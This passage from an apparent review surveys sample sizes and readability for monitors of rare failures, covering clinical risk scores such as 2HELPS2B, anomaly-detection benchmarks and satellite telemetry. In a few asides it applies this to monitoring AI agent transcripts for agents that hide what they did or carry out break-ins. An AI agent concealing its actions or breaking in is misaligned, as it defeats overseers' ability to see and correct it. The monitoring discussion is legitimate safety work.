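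Van der Ploeg and colleagues reserved half of the artificial patients for testing and drew training samples of increasing size, from 200 patients upwards, from the other half. They repeated the procedure 100 times at each size. They defined optimism as the AUC on the training sample minus the AUC on the test half, and considered a method to have enough data once its optimism fell below 0.01, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

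Logistic regression generally needed 20 to 50 events per variable, which for 12 predictors means 240 to 600 positives. The requirement varied between groups: it was 18 to 23 events per variable for brain injury and 55 to 127 in most of the cancer simulations. Random forests needed 850 events per variable in the cancer group when a forest had generated the outcomes, and they never met the standard when any other model had generated them. Neural networks and support vector machines also needed far more than regression.

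These figures are weaker evidence against forests than they seem. A forest's trees nearly memorise their training cases, so its training AUC is very high however well it performs on new patients, which makes the optimism large. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that forests and regression performed similarly on new patients. In the cancer group, for instance, regression had an AUC of 0.797 and the forest 0.784 when a regression had generated the outcomes. When a neural network had generated them, the forest had 0.810 and regression 0.802. A forest's training AUC will badly mislead an analyst who doesn't also test the forest on separate patients.

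Forests did much better than regression when a forest had generated the outcomes. For brain injury, the AUCs were 0.988 and 0.817. Much of this lead probably comes from the copying of patients. The brain-injury data contained ten copies of each patient, so almost every patient in the test half also had a copy in the training half, and forests are good at matching such copies.

A person can follow a small decision tree from top to bottom, yet single trees did poorly in nearly every comparison, which is evidence against the idea that readable models need fewer labels. When a regression had generated the brain-scan results, the tree's AUC was 0.562, barely better than guessing, while regression scored 0.786. More data did not help. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that a tree's restrictions suit these patients poorly, because it has to cut continuous variables such as age into steps and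 assumes interactions between predictors that may not exist.

The study's conditions favoured regression, because the relationships in all three groups were close to linear and the flexible methods ran on default settings. The study also provides little evidence about extreme scarcity, since even the smallest training samples in the brain-scan group contained about 15 positives. Van der Ploeg and colleagues concluded that every method predicts poorly with very small datasets.

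### Where flexible models overtake regression

A more recent simulation tuned the flexible methods and used a stricter measure. Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, looked at the average gap between the risk a model predicts for a patient and the patient's true risk, which they knew because they had simulated it. An existing formula gives the number of patients that logistic regression needs to keep this gap down to a target e:

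n = exp[(−0.508 + 0.259 ln p + 0.504 ln k − ln e) / 0.544]

where p is the base rate and k is the number of parameters. Their first dataset came from 217,216 people admitted to hospital with heart attacks and related conditions, of whom 6.3 per cent died there. With ten predictors and a target of 2 percentage points, the formula asks for 1,182 patients, about 75 of whom will have died.

When the simulated outcomes followed a regression, regression had an average error of 1.56 points, well within that target. The flexible methods were random forests, bagging (a forest whose trees can all use every predictor) and boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. When boosting had generated the outcomes, it needed about two to three times as many patients as the formula recommends. Forests had an average error of 6.2 points on outcomes generated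 by a forest, and the error was still 5.2 points with nearly 13 times as many patients.

The most informative comparison used outcomes that depended on each predictor alone and on every pair of predictors, so they suited none of the methods. The regression left out all the pairs.

| Patients in training | Deaths | Regression: average error (points) | Boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
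| 1,182 | 75 | 2.83 | 3.06 | 3.47 |
| 2,005 | 126 | 2.63 | 2.79 | 3.30 |
| 4,225 | 266 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 3.14 |
| 8,138 | 513 | 2.39 | 2.28 | 3.10 |
| 15,105 | 951 | 2.35 | 2.15 | 3.16 |

Regression did better than boosting with up to about 270 deaths, even though its assumptions were false, and boosting did better with more. This would be expected if restriction makes up for a shortage of positives, but the differences were small, at a few tenths of a percentage point in either direction. Similarly, on the data that boosting had generated, the two were level with 75 deaths, at 2.38 points for regression and 2.37 for boosting. Boosting benefited from having generated the data only when there were more patients.

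Regression loses this early advantage if the relationships it assumes are far enough from the real ones. The second dataset covered 54,081 patients with heart failure, and the relationship between their risk and some measurements was curved. A regression limited to straight lines had an average error of 4.29 points with 330 deaths in the training data, and training on more than three times as many patients only reduced it to 4.04. Boosting did better at every size. But a regression that fitted a smooth curve to each continuous measurement had the lowest error, at 2.79 points with the smallest training set and 1.45 with the largest. Doctors can still read this model by plotting the curve for each measurement. The best choice on these data was therefore a readable model, but its designers had checked for curves first, using tens of thousands of patients.

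Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues also found that a forest gave most patients in the heart-attack data a predicted risk of exactly zero. A forest estimates risk as the share of its trees that vote "positive", and with deaths at 6 per cent, most of them got no such votes. This matters for rare failures because a monitor that gives most cases the same score cannot rank them, and lowering the threshold will not recover the positives among them. The usual remedies for rare positives are to duplicate them, discard negatives, penalise missed positives more heavily or recalibrate the probabilities afterwards. In small trials, none of these improved every measure of performance.

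The datasets may have put the random forests at a disadvantage. Both had few predictors, all of them strong, so the trees tended to be similar, and averaging similar trees does little to improve predictions. Boosting is a fairer test of flexible methods on datasets like these.

Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues found that a formula designed for regression also gave adequate sample sizes for testing all the tree-based methods, so the type of model did not change the calculation. Suppose a monitor has an AUC of 0.862 and deaths occur at the rate in the heart-attack data. Estimating that AUC to within about 0.05 requires 880 patients, 55 of whom die. Estimating it to within 0.02 requires 5,525 patients and 348 deaths.

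### Comparisons on real patients

The results of a simulation depend partly on how the researcher chooses to generate the data, a problem that comparisons on real records avoid. The best-known review of these comparisons, by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019), covered 71 studies that used both machine learning and logistic regression to predict yes-or-no outcomes from tables of patient data. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the review's 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias showed no advantage for machine learning in AUC.

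The median study in the review had only 8 events per variable, according to Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues. That is well within the range where their simulations and those of van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest flexible models perform poorly. The review may therefore show mainly that flexible models have no advantage on small datasets. It didn't examine whether the differences between studies came from sample size, the number of predictors or careless tuning. Because 56 of the 71 studies did not report whether predicted risks matched observed ones, the finding mainly concerns how well models rank patients by risk.

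Researchers also tend to use flexible methods where they are least suitable. In a review of cancer studies that Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues cite, machine-learning models had a median of 3.4 events per variable, compared with 8 for regression models. But another review, which Hu and colleagues cite, found that 73 per cent of regression models for yes-or-no outcomes had fewer patients than the recommended minimum. With samples this small, two teams that follow the same procedure on different patients from the same population can estimate very different risks for the same person, whichever method they use.

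Hu and colleagues argue that no method is best everywhere. Medical tables usually have few predictors, noisy measurements and modest numbers of patients, which suits regression. Flexible models are clearly better on scans and free text. Rudin likewise distinguishes noisy tables from images and language. Hu and colleagues would rather see money spent on better data than on further comparisons of algorithms.

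Hu and colleagues count a regression as machine learning if an algorithm picks its variables or tunes its penalties. By that definition, machine learning produced one of the most readable monitors in medicine, so the comparison in these reviews is also not quite one between readable and unreadable monitors.

### How an algorithm found the 2HELPS2B score

*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes RiskSLIM, the algorithm that produced the 2HELPS2B seizure score. The dataset had 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, with 87 candidate variables per recording. Seizures followed in 12.5 per cent of cases, or about 680 positives, which is about 8 per variable.

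RiskSLIM looks for the points that minimise

average log loss + C × number of items in the score

The log loss of a recording is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the score gave to what happened. If the score gives a patient a 12 per cent risk of seizures, the log loss is 2.1 if the patient has a seizure and 0.13 if not. C is a small number that sets how much worse the fit may become in exchange for dropping an item. The points must be whole numbers, typically between −5 and 5. Doctors can add further conditions. For this score they allowed at most six items and ruled out points with the wrong sign, so that an earlier seizure, for example, could never lower the risk.

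With six items, there are about 500 million ways to choose them from 87 variables, and a million ways to assign non-zero whole-number points from −5 to 5 to each choice. To avoid trying them all, the algorithm divides the possible scores into regions, calculates a limit on how well any score in a region could fit, and discards the region if it has already found a score that fits better than that limit. If it runs to the end, it has proved that no permitted score fits the training data better than the one it found. If that score is still poor, the doctors know that their conditions are too strict and that further searching is pointless.

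The more common way to make a points score is to fit a regression and round its weights, but the resulting score can perform poorly. On a public collection of emails, Ustun and Rudin found that rounding removed all but one item from a spam score, leaving it with an AUC of 0.620, while RiskSLIM's five-item score reached 0.928.

For seizures, RiskSLIM settled on the six items of 2HELPS2B, with two points for the brief rhythmic bursts and one for each of the others. A recent event that merely looked like a seizure counts as an earlier seizure. The risk follows from the total:

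risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total))

Suspected seizures score 1, so a patient with bleeding in the brain whose right arm began to twitch rhythmically this morning starts with 1 point. An hour of recording shows sharp discharges that repeat at regular intervals on one side of the brain, which adds 1. The total is 2 and the risk is 1/(1 + e), or 27 per cent. If the discharges came more than twice a second, the total would be 3 and the risk 50 per cent. A neurologist who thinks the twitching was only a tremor can take a point off the original 2 and see at once that the risk falls to 12 per cent.

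In cross-validation, the six-item score was less accurate than penalised regressions that used 26 to 29 variables, with an AUC of 0.819 against 0.84. The doctors later asked for a version with at most four items that would be quicker to fill in, and its AUC was 0.801. With 680 positives, the extra restriction lowered the AUC by about 0.02, and the doctors could judge whether the shorter form was worth that loss.

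RiskSLIM would be of little use with three positives, since a vast number of possible scores would fit them perfectly. But people can write a points score without training data. Ustun and Rudin mention CHADS₂, a widely used stroke risk score for which a panel of experts chose the items and points. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Experts can write such a score only if they already know what tends to precede the failure.

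### The score against a neural network

Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) compared the score with two less restricted models in *Comparison of machine learning models for seizure prediction in hospitalized patients*, using 7,716 recordings from three medical centres. One model was an elastic net, a logistic regression that penalises large weights. The other was a multilayer neural network with, by a rough count, 67,000 weights. They trained on 4,629 recordings, of which 17 per cent contained seizures, and tested on the other 3,087. The training set had about 20 recordings with seizures for each of the 39 candidate variables, which is at the lower end of the range in which van der Ploeg and colleagues found regression to be stable.

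They also ran RiskSLIM again from scratch, and it chose the same six items with the same points. This suggests that the score wasn't a fluke of one sample, but the evidence is limited because many of the recordings had also been used to produce the original score.

| Result on the 3,087 test recordings | Neural network | Elastic net | 2HELPS2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Patients placed at low risk (below 5%) | 38% | 31% | 43% |
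| Low-risk patients who had no seizure | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The score's AUC is slightly lower than either rival's, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each comparison). In 100 random pairs of one patient with seizures and one without, the network would put about two more pairs in the right order than the score would. Struck and colleagues prefer the score because it is simple and cleared the most patients, who could then do without long and expensive recordings.

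The second reason is weaker than the first. All three models cleared patients whose predicted risk was below 5 per cent, and the score gives everyone with a total of 0 a risk just under that threshold. Clearing more patients at the same 97 per cent also means missing more seizures. On these rounded figures, about 40 of the patients the score cleared had seizures, compared with about 35 for the network and 29 for the elastic net, out of some 480 patients with seizures in the test group. A hospital that wanted the network to clear 43 per cent of patients could have raised its threshold slightly.

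Struck and colleagues also simulated a hospital that records for only one hour. Using data from other patients, they estimated that about 70 per cent of the telltale patterns would appear in that time. The AUCs fell to 0.82 for both the network and the elastic net and 0.81 for the score, so the order stayed the same. Struck and colleagues conclude that other learning methods would add little and that improvement will have to come from new kinds of input, such as automated measurements of brain waves or oxygen levels in the brain.

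### What the experts supplied

All three models in this comparison, including the neural network, used specialists' notes as input rather than the raw brain-wave recordings. The specialists, who were certified in a standard terminology, had read every recording and noted which patterns it contained. They had therefore already done the hardest part of the task, which probably explains why the models performed so similarly. It also means that the comparison doesn't show how a network trained on the raw signal would perform.

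*Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* indicates how much experts' readings of the recordings help predict seizures. Clinical facts such as age and earlier seizures gave an AUC of 0.65, the experts' notes on the recordings gave 0.82, and the two together gave 0.84. The 2HELPS2B score, which reduces both to six items, reached 0.81.

So the score needs fewer labels to train than a neural network usually does, but it needs an expert for every new patient. That suits a hospital, where a neurologist reads the recording anyway. The developer with ten million transcripts could write a similar score with items such as "the agent hid what it was doing", but could not pay a security engineer to fill it in ten million times. The items would have to be things that a program can check, such as a deleted log file, or another model would have to read the transcripts.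 If a model reads them, its judgements on each item are hard to interpret, even though the sum is still easy to follow.

### Tests on new patients

Other hospitals can easily test a points score, because they need only the scorecard and someone who knows the terminology. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) applied the 2HELPS2B score to 2,111 new patients at six centres, 471 of whom had seizures. The AUC was 0.804, close to the 0.819 in the original study.

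| Total | Predicted risk | Seizures among the original 5,427 | Seizures among the 2,111 new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

At scores of 1 or more, the new patients had slightly more seizures than predicted. This is unsurprising, since seizures were more common among them overall (22 per cent) than in the data used to build the score. The average gap was 4 percentage points, within the limit of 5 that the investigators had set.

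The investigators then calculated the score from the first hour alone, leaving out patients who had a seizure in that hour. Among the 594 patients with a total of 0, 3.1 per cent went on to have a seizure. They therefore recommend recording for one hour for a total of 0, 12 hours for a total of 1, and at least 24 hours for anything higher. Doctors can see the monitor's error rate under these rules, and one who thinks 3 per cent is too high can record for longer. The published curves show that 3.3 hours of recording would bring the rate below 2 per cent. However, the study used existing medical files and counted any finding that a file did not mention as absent.

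Hsiao and colleagues, who were not part of the group that developed the score, tested it on short routine recordings. They collected 670 recordings from one intensive care unit in Taiwan and excluded 26 that already showed a seizure. The score predicted seizures in the next 24 hours with an AUC of 0.881. A threshold of 2 points flagged 70 per cent of the 86 recordings that preceded a seizure and 12 per cent of those that did not, so slightly under half of the flagged recordings were true positives. Of the recordings that scored 1, 12 per cent preceded a seizure, which is the share that the score predicts.

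No recording with a total of 0 was followed by a detected seizure within a day, but the investigators may have missed silent seizures. The hospital had no equipment for continuous recording, so they mostly counted seizures that staff could see. The score also relied heavily on the item for earlier seizures, which applied to 79 of the 86 positives. A doctor at this hospital who only asked about earlier seizures would have found most of the patients at risk, along with many false positives.

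The score has held up on several groups of patients, which is a better record than most monitors of rare failures have. But its developers had about 680 positives, and the 2020 test had another 471. The score's success shows that a readable monitor can come close to a flexible one when there are hundreds of positives and experts prepare the inputs, though it doesn't show how either would perform with only five positives.

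### Models that have already practised on other tables

The flexible models in these comparisons learned only from the patients at hand. TabPFN, a neural network for tables, is trained beforehand on millions of artificial tables, which its developers generate using random networks of cause and effect. They hide the labels of some rows in each table and train TabPFN to predict them from the remaining rows. A hospital can then give the trained model its labelled patient records together with a new patient's record, and the model returns a probability for the new patient in a single pass, without changing its weights.

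The network has, in effect, learned how to learn from small tables. Its prior information comes from the artificial tables, which might, for example, favour simple causal relationships over tangled ones. It has millions of weights but fits none of them to the hospital's patients, so the amount of data it needs is less closely tied to its flexibility. The figure of 20 to 50 events per variable for regression, and the much larger ones for forests and neural networks, therefore do not apply to it. Whether it does better than regression on thirty positives depends on how closely the artificial tables resemble medical ones, which doctors cannot check by reading the weights.

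A fair comparison would train TabPFN and a regression on the same few positives and test both on several hundred other positives. The regression should allow curves and have its signs fixed by experts, since the heart-failure simulations show how much worse a plain one can do. The seizure data would leave little room for improvement, because a network with 67,000 weights gained only 0.02 in AUC over a six-item scorecard, and a better learning method cannot recover information missing from the experts' notes.

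## Benchmarks of industrial and general anomaly detection

Operators of factories and spacecraft seldom have the hundreds of positive examples that the seizure researchers had. Their machines run normally nearly all the time, so operators collect millions of normal readings but few faults. The faults also differ from one another, partly because engineers who find the cause of one usually try to prevent it from recurring. Someone who knows the machine has to go through the record and mark where each fault began.

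*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) released 17.5 years of readings from two satellites. The roughly 1.55 billion measurements contain only 148 anomalies, the field's term for positives. The agency's own fault reports usually gave approximate times and listed only a small fraction of the affected channels (a channel is the record of one sensor or status flag). Engineers often hadn't reported well-known faults at all. Machine-learning specialists had to search the whole record again, and over several rounds they found anomalies that the engineers had overlooked.

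### Learning from normal data alone

When normal cases are plentiful and failures are rare, engineers often train a monitor on normal cases only. The monitor then flags whatever lies far from normal operation. One of the oldest methods, and still one of the best, measures the distance from a new case to its nearest neighbours among the stored normal cases.

Suppose a pump runs at two speeds. At the slow speed, an engineer has recorded normal readings of 60 °C with a vibration of 2.0 mm/s and 62 °C with 2.2 mm/s. At the fast speed, the normal readings are 80 °C with 4.0 mm/s and 82 °C with 4.2 mm/s. To make the two sensors comparable, the engineer counts 5 °C or 0.5 mm/s as one unit:

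distance = √[(difference in temperature / 5)² + (difference in vibration / 0.5)²]

The score of a new reading is its distance to the nearest stored one. A reading of 61 °C and 2.0 mm/s scores 0.2, while a reading of 80 °C and 2.1 mm/s scores 3.6. The pump often reaches 80 °C and often vibrates that little, but it has not done both at once before. Engineers usually take the distance to the fifth or tenth nearest reading instead, so that one odd stored reading can't give a fault a low score.

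The engineer can set a threshold without seeing any faults. If 10 out of 1,000 further normal readings score above 1.5, a threshold of 1.5 gives a false positive rate of about 1 per cent. But normal readings can't be used to estimate recall, which depends on how much future faults differ from normal operation. Every reading may stay close to normal during a slow leak. A healthy pump may also behave unusually after a planned overhaul.

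The choice of units is also an assumption. If the engineer had counted 50 °C as one unit, the suspicious reading would have scored only 0.4, about the same as the distance between the two normal readings at the slow speed.

How readable this method is depends on the features it uses. It has no learned weights, and an engineer can look up the nearest normal readings and see that the pump has the temperature of one speed and the vibration of the other. With hundreds of unnamed features, such as those a neural network extracts from a photograph, an engineer learns very little from the same lookup.

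### A rule in two lines of code

Researchers long compared such methods on ADBench, a collection of 57 datasets on which Songqiao Han and colleagues tested 30 methods in 2022. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues (2025) point out that the old methods did well there. Among methods that use no labels, nearest neighbours ranked first for anomalies far from all normal data, and the only two neural networks ranked last and second to last. No method was clearly ahead overall, but differences appeared when Han and colleagues separated the kinds of anomaly. For example, LOF, which compares how crowded a case's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, ranked lower overall but was best at finding cases that are odd only for their immediate surroundings.

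Röchner and colleagues then entered a deliberately crude competitor, which takes two lines of code:

score = share of features below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data

Röchner and colleagues tested a rule that scores each observation by the fraction of its features with extreme values, so a machine with ten sensors, three of which show extreme values, scores 0.3. They trained the rule and four established methods on normal data and ranked them by AUC on each ADBench dataset. On average, the rule ranked second, behind DTE, a recent method based on diffusion models, and slightly ahead of two neural networks and an older boundary-fitting method. None of the differences between the rule and the other methods was statistically significant.

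But the rule would give the suspicious pump a score of zero, because neither its temperature nor its vibration is extreme. Röchner and colleagues describe a similar limitation, where the rule can't detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal cases.

The result is therefore better evidence about ADBench than about the rule. Many of the benchmark's anomalies are probably extreme in at least one feature, and almost any method will find those. Averaging ranks over dozens of unrelated datasets also hides the cases in which one method is much better than another. Röchner and colleagues want researchers to compare methods on groups of datasets with the same kind of anomaly and the same purpose. They acknowledge the objection that with more categories and measures, developers could more easily pick one that favours their method. They reply that researchers should decide on the question before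 choosing the method.

The result is still mildly encouraging for someone choosing a monitor. An engineer with good reason to expect faults to appear as extreme values can use a rule that anyone can read, and may lose little by it. That reason has to come from knowledge of the machine, because a good average score on ADBench doesn't show how a particular machine's faults will appear.

### What a few labelled anomalies add

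The quantile rule and nearest neighbours don't use known faults. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) built WSADBench, a successor to ADBench, to find out how much a few labelled faults help. They ran 36 methods on 61 datasets (47 of tables, 5 of images, 5 of texts and 4 of videos) in more than 700,000 experiments. In the main tests on tables, images and texts, they labelled some of the anomalies and left the rest of the training data unlabelled, so a few anomalies remained hidden among the normal cases. They ran all methods with default settings.

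One of the specialised methods is DevNet, a neural network that gives each case a score. Its training pulls the scores of unlabelled cases towards the middle of a bell curve and pushes those of labelled anomalies many standard deviations above it. CatBoost and XGBoost are general-purpose boosting programs. LimiX, like TabPFN, is a network that its developers have already trained on other tables. ECOD uses no labels and adds up how extreme a case is in each feature:

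score = −Σ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of training cases at least as extreme as the case being scored in feature j, in the same direction. ECOD is closely related to the quantile rule, and a person can see how much each feature contributes to the score.

The table gives the average AUC-PR across the 47 tabular datasets. The first four columns of figures use a fixed number of labelled anomalies, and the last three use a fixed share.

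| Method | 1 label | 5 | 10 | 50 | 1% labelled | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 0.517 | 0.610 | 0.648 | 0.697 | 0.555 | 0.666 | 0.722 |
| CatBoost | 0.457 | 0.635 | 0.689 | 0.809 | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.883 |
| XGBoost | 0.430 | 0.558 | 0.630 | 0.766 | 0.241 | 0.622 | 0.858 |
| TabPFN | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.735 | 0.842 | 0.528 | 0.770 | 0.900 |
| LimiX | 0.515 | 0.688 | 0.745 | 0.844 | 0.585 | 0.771 | 0.903 |
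| ECOD (no labels) | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.365 |

With 1 per cent of anomalies labelled, DevNet scored 0.555 and CatBoost 0.521. Yao and colleagues conclude that specialised methods are better only when labels are extremely scarce. Even this overstates DevNet's advantage, because LimiX, which was not designed for anomaly detection, scored 0.585 with the same share of labels. DevNet and LimiX scored the same with a single label. With three, CatBoost matched DevNet, and beyond that DevNet gained much less from additional labels than the others did.

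The scores behind these averages vary widely, with most standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.3. With one labelled anomaly, Yao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the pretrained networks, the boosting programs and the methods of DevNet's type. The number of labelled anomalies in the "1 per cent" setting also depends on the table. It is several hundred in the largest, which has about 37,000 anomalies, while a table of wines has only ten anomalies altogether. The columns with fixed numbers of labelled anomalies are therefore more useful to someone with five known failures.

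XGBoost's score of 0.241 is hard to believe as a general result, because it is lower than the 0.430 XGBoost reached with one label and lower than ECOD's score with none. Something about the default settings or the experiment probably explains it, so it is poor evidence that boosting fails when labels are scarce.

A single label doesn't always help. With one labelled anomaly, three of the specialised networks (DeepSAD, RoSAS and REPEN) scored between 0.332 and 0.353 on tables, slightly below ECOD, which used no labels. On images, DevNet scored 0.333 with one label, while an isolation forest scored 0.360 without labels. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags the cases that only a few splits isolate.

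More unlabelled data did little to make up for missing labels. When Yao and colleagues increased the unlabelled cases from 20 to 1,000, the AUC-PR of most methods rose by less than 0.05 with only one labelled anomaly. The gain could reach 0.4 with between 10 and 50 labelled anomalies. A developer with three labelled break-ins should therefore expect little benefit from adding a million unlabelled transcripts.

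Almost all the methods that did well with few labels are unreadable neural networks or large collections of trees. DevNet needs fewer labels because it assumes how scores are distributed, and LimiX because of its earlier training, but neither makes the network readable. However, WSADBench does not show that readable models would have done worse, because its 36 methods include no points score, rule list or logistic regression. The closest is ECOD, which does not use the labels.

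### Wrong labels and new kinds of fault

Yao and colleagues also deliberately mislabelled some cases, and found that marking normal cases as anomalies did more harm than marking anomalies as normal. They explain that false anomalies distort the pattern a monitor has to learn, while a mislabelled anomaly only joins the unlabelled cases, which already include some anomalies. Class imbalance may add to the effect. In a table with 10,000 normal cases and 100 anomalies, an error rate of 5 per cent in each class creates 500 false anomalies and hides five real ones.

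Among the pretrained networks, TabPFN kept its performance over a wide range of these error rates and collapsed only when both kinds of error were very common. LimiX was slightly better with correct labels but declined at much lower error rates. A hospital whose specialists disagree about sepsis might therefore prefer TabPFN, even though LimiX has the higher score in the table above.

Automatic label cleaning did not reliably help. Yao and colleagues tried Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that are probably wrong. When normal cases had been marked as anomalies, cleaning raised the AUC-PR of one network, TabM, by 0.082, but lowered TabPFN's by 0.032 and DevNet's by 0.017. They suspect that the program also removes correct labels of difficult cases. With only five labelled anomalies, removing one correct label discards a fifth of them, so an expert should review these labels by hand.

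A more serious problem for anyone with a few known failures is that the next one may be of a new kind. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues trained the methods on anomalies far from the normal cases, then tested them on a mixture of these and new kinds closer to the normal cases. DevNet and similar methods performed best when the test contained no new kinds, but fell behind the pretrained networks and CatBoost as the share of new kinds grew.

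On photographs of metal nuts, for example, DevNet gave high scores to the kinds of defect it had been trained on and scores near zero to the others. GANomaly, a network that learns to reconstruct normal cases, detected both old and new kinds of defect, but with many false positives. LimiX detected both with fewer false positives. If a developer's three labelled break-ins all used the same method of entry, a monitor trained on them could likewise learn to recognise that method and little else.

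The video experiments are a reason to distrust some earlier claims of progress. AR-Net, a fairly simple method from 2020, came first with every way of preparing the videos that Yao and colleagues tried, ahead of several newer and more complicated methods. They attribute this partly to most researchers having reported results from whichever stage of training did best on the test videos, a choice that requires the test labels. Yao and colleagues always used the last stage, and methods whose performance fluctuated during training lost their advantage.

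### Inspecting products by camera

Factories also look for defects in photographs of their products. The best-known benchmark, MVTec AD, has 5,354 images, and 23.5 per cent of them show a defect. Its training images show only defect-free products. For metal nuts, it has 220 training images and a test set with 22 images of defect-free nuts and 93 of defective ones, covering four kinds of defect.

This test set has too few negatives, which is the reverse of the usual shortage. A monitor that wrongly flags none of the 22 sound nuts could still have a false positive rate of almost 13 per cent. At that rate, if one nut in a thousand is defective, a monitor with perfect recall would have a PPV of 0.8 per cent. A factory can easily photograph more sound nuts, and should do so before it relies on a good result from this benchmark.

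Comparing raw images pixel by pixel works badly, because a slight turn of the nut changes thousands of pixels. But Röchner and colleagues note that nearest neighbours can work well on images after suitable preparation. PatchCore, one of the most successful inspection methods, prepares images with a network already trained to recognise everyday objects. The network converts each small patch of the defect-free images into a list of numbers, and PatchCore stores a representative selection of these lists. It then converts each patch of a new image in the same way and measures its distance to the nearest stored list. The largest distance determines the image's score, and a map of all the distances shows where the suspected defect is.

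PatchCore needs no defective images for training and performs almost perfectly on MVTec AD. It uses distances between features that people can't interpret, but an inspector can look at the spot it marks and see whether there is a scratch. The inspector can check each alarm this way, but can't learn from these checks which scratches PatchCore would miss.

Because several methods had nearly solved MVTec AD, its makers released a harder successor, MVTec AD 2, in 2025. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting, and the leading methods at the time did much worse on it than on the original. A change in lighting is an example of distribution shift because the product is sound but its picture no longer resembles the stored ones.

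Newer "few-shot" methods need even fewer images, often between one and sixteen, and these usually show sound products rather than defects. Some, such as WinCLIP, also compare parts of an image with written descriptions of sound and damaged objects, much as a prompted monitor works from an instruction. Few-shot methods are useful when a factory starts making a new product, though testing them still requires real defects.

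### Satellite telemetry

Most satellite control centres still rely on limit checks, which raise an alarm when a sensor reading leaves a range that engineers have set. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that these checks are easy to understand and work in surprisingly many situations. But a satellite can have thousands of channels, and some faults are visible only in how several channels change together.

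They trained eight kinds of algorithm on the first half of each mission and tested them on the second. Because operators dislike false alarms more than missed anomalies, they ranked the algorithms by a score that gives PPV more weight than recall:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × PPV × recall / (0.25 × PPV + recall)

They counted events rather than single measurements, so that a long anomaly weighs no more than a short one. They also multiplied the PPV by the share of normal time without an alarm, because otherwise a monitor whose alarm never stopped would get a perfect score.

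| Test | Best algorithm | PPV | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | Telemanom with pruning | 99.9% | 42% |
| Mission 1, all 58 monitored channels | Telemanom with pruning | 5% | 87% |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Isolation forest on short stretches of data | 95% | 94% |
| Mission 2, all 47 monitored channels | Limit of five standard deviations | 20% | 97% |

Telemanom is a neural network that predicts the next readings from earlier ones and flags large errors. Pruning discards its weaker detections. The best performer on all of Mission 2's channels was the simplest entry, a rule that flags a channel when it moves more than five standard deviations from its normal average. Telemanom's positive predictive value (PPV) on those channels was 6 per cent. But on all of Mission 1's channels, the five-deviation rule had a PPV of only 0.2 per cent, so neither kind of monitor was better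 on both satellites.

Every algorithm struggled with the full sets of channels. If 58 channels each gave a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, independently of one another, at least one would give a false alarm on 44 per cent of days. Kotowski and colleagues add that channels depend on one another, so a single false detection often spreads to many irrelevant channels.

The good results on Mission 2 also depend heavily on detecting events that aren't faults. Its record contains 31 anomalies and 613 "rare nominal events", such as planned manoeuvres and resets. The figures in the table count the detection of either as correct, because none of the algorithms could tell them apart. The test half contained nine real anomalies, which no algorithm could pick out accurately. Even finding all nine would have shown only that a monitor's recall is above 72 per cent.

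The benchmark puts readable monitors at a disadvantage. Kotowski and colleagues chose the missions partly because engineers had reported anomalies there that were hard to detect with limit checks. They also removed the names of channels and commands to protect confidential information, which prevents anyone from writing rules based on physics, such as "the heater is on but the temperature is falling". So the benchmark compares what algorithms can learn from numbers alone, without the engineering knowledge that a readable monitor would use.

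A more recent comparison suggests that labels help most when there are many channels. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three neural networks on labelled data from the same satellites and compared them with ECOD. On six channels of Mission 1, ECOD had a PPV of 60 per cent and a recall of 25 per cent, slightly better than the 50 and 23 per cent of the most balanced network. On the full set of channels, ECOD's PPV fell to 8 per cent, while a network that learns which channels influence each other reached a PPV of 83 per cent and a recall of 63 per cent.

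This is plausible, because ECOD treats each channel separately and can't detect unusual combinations of channel values. But the comparison is rough. Nguyen and colleagues' accuracies for the networks do not follow from their own event-based formula, so they may have scored the networks and ECOD differently. The networks also had labels for the whole first half of the mission, far more than an operator with five known faults would have.

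Engineers can also combine readable features with a complex model. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) describes one of the best entries in the agency's public competition. The entry computes simple statistics and searches the telemetry curves for characteristic shapes, then passes the results through several layers of models. An engineer could understand each of these inputs but would find it harder to understand how the layers combine them.

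### What operators want to know with an alarm

Kotowski and colleagues asked the spacecraft engineers what they need from a monitor and ranked the answers. Above all, the engineers want it to find real anomalies without false alarms. Next, they want to know which subsystems are affected, and then which channels. They care less about getting one alarm per anomaly, accurate timing and the exact duration.

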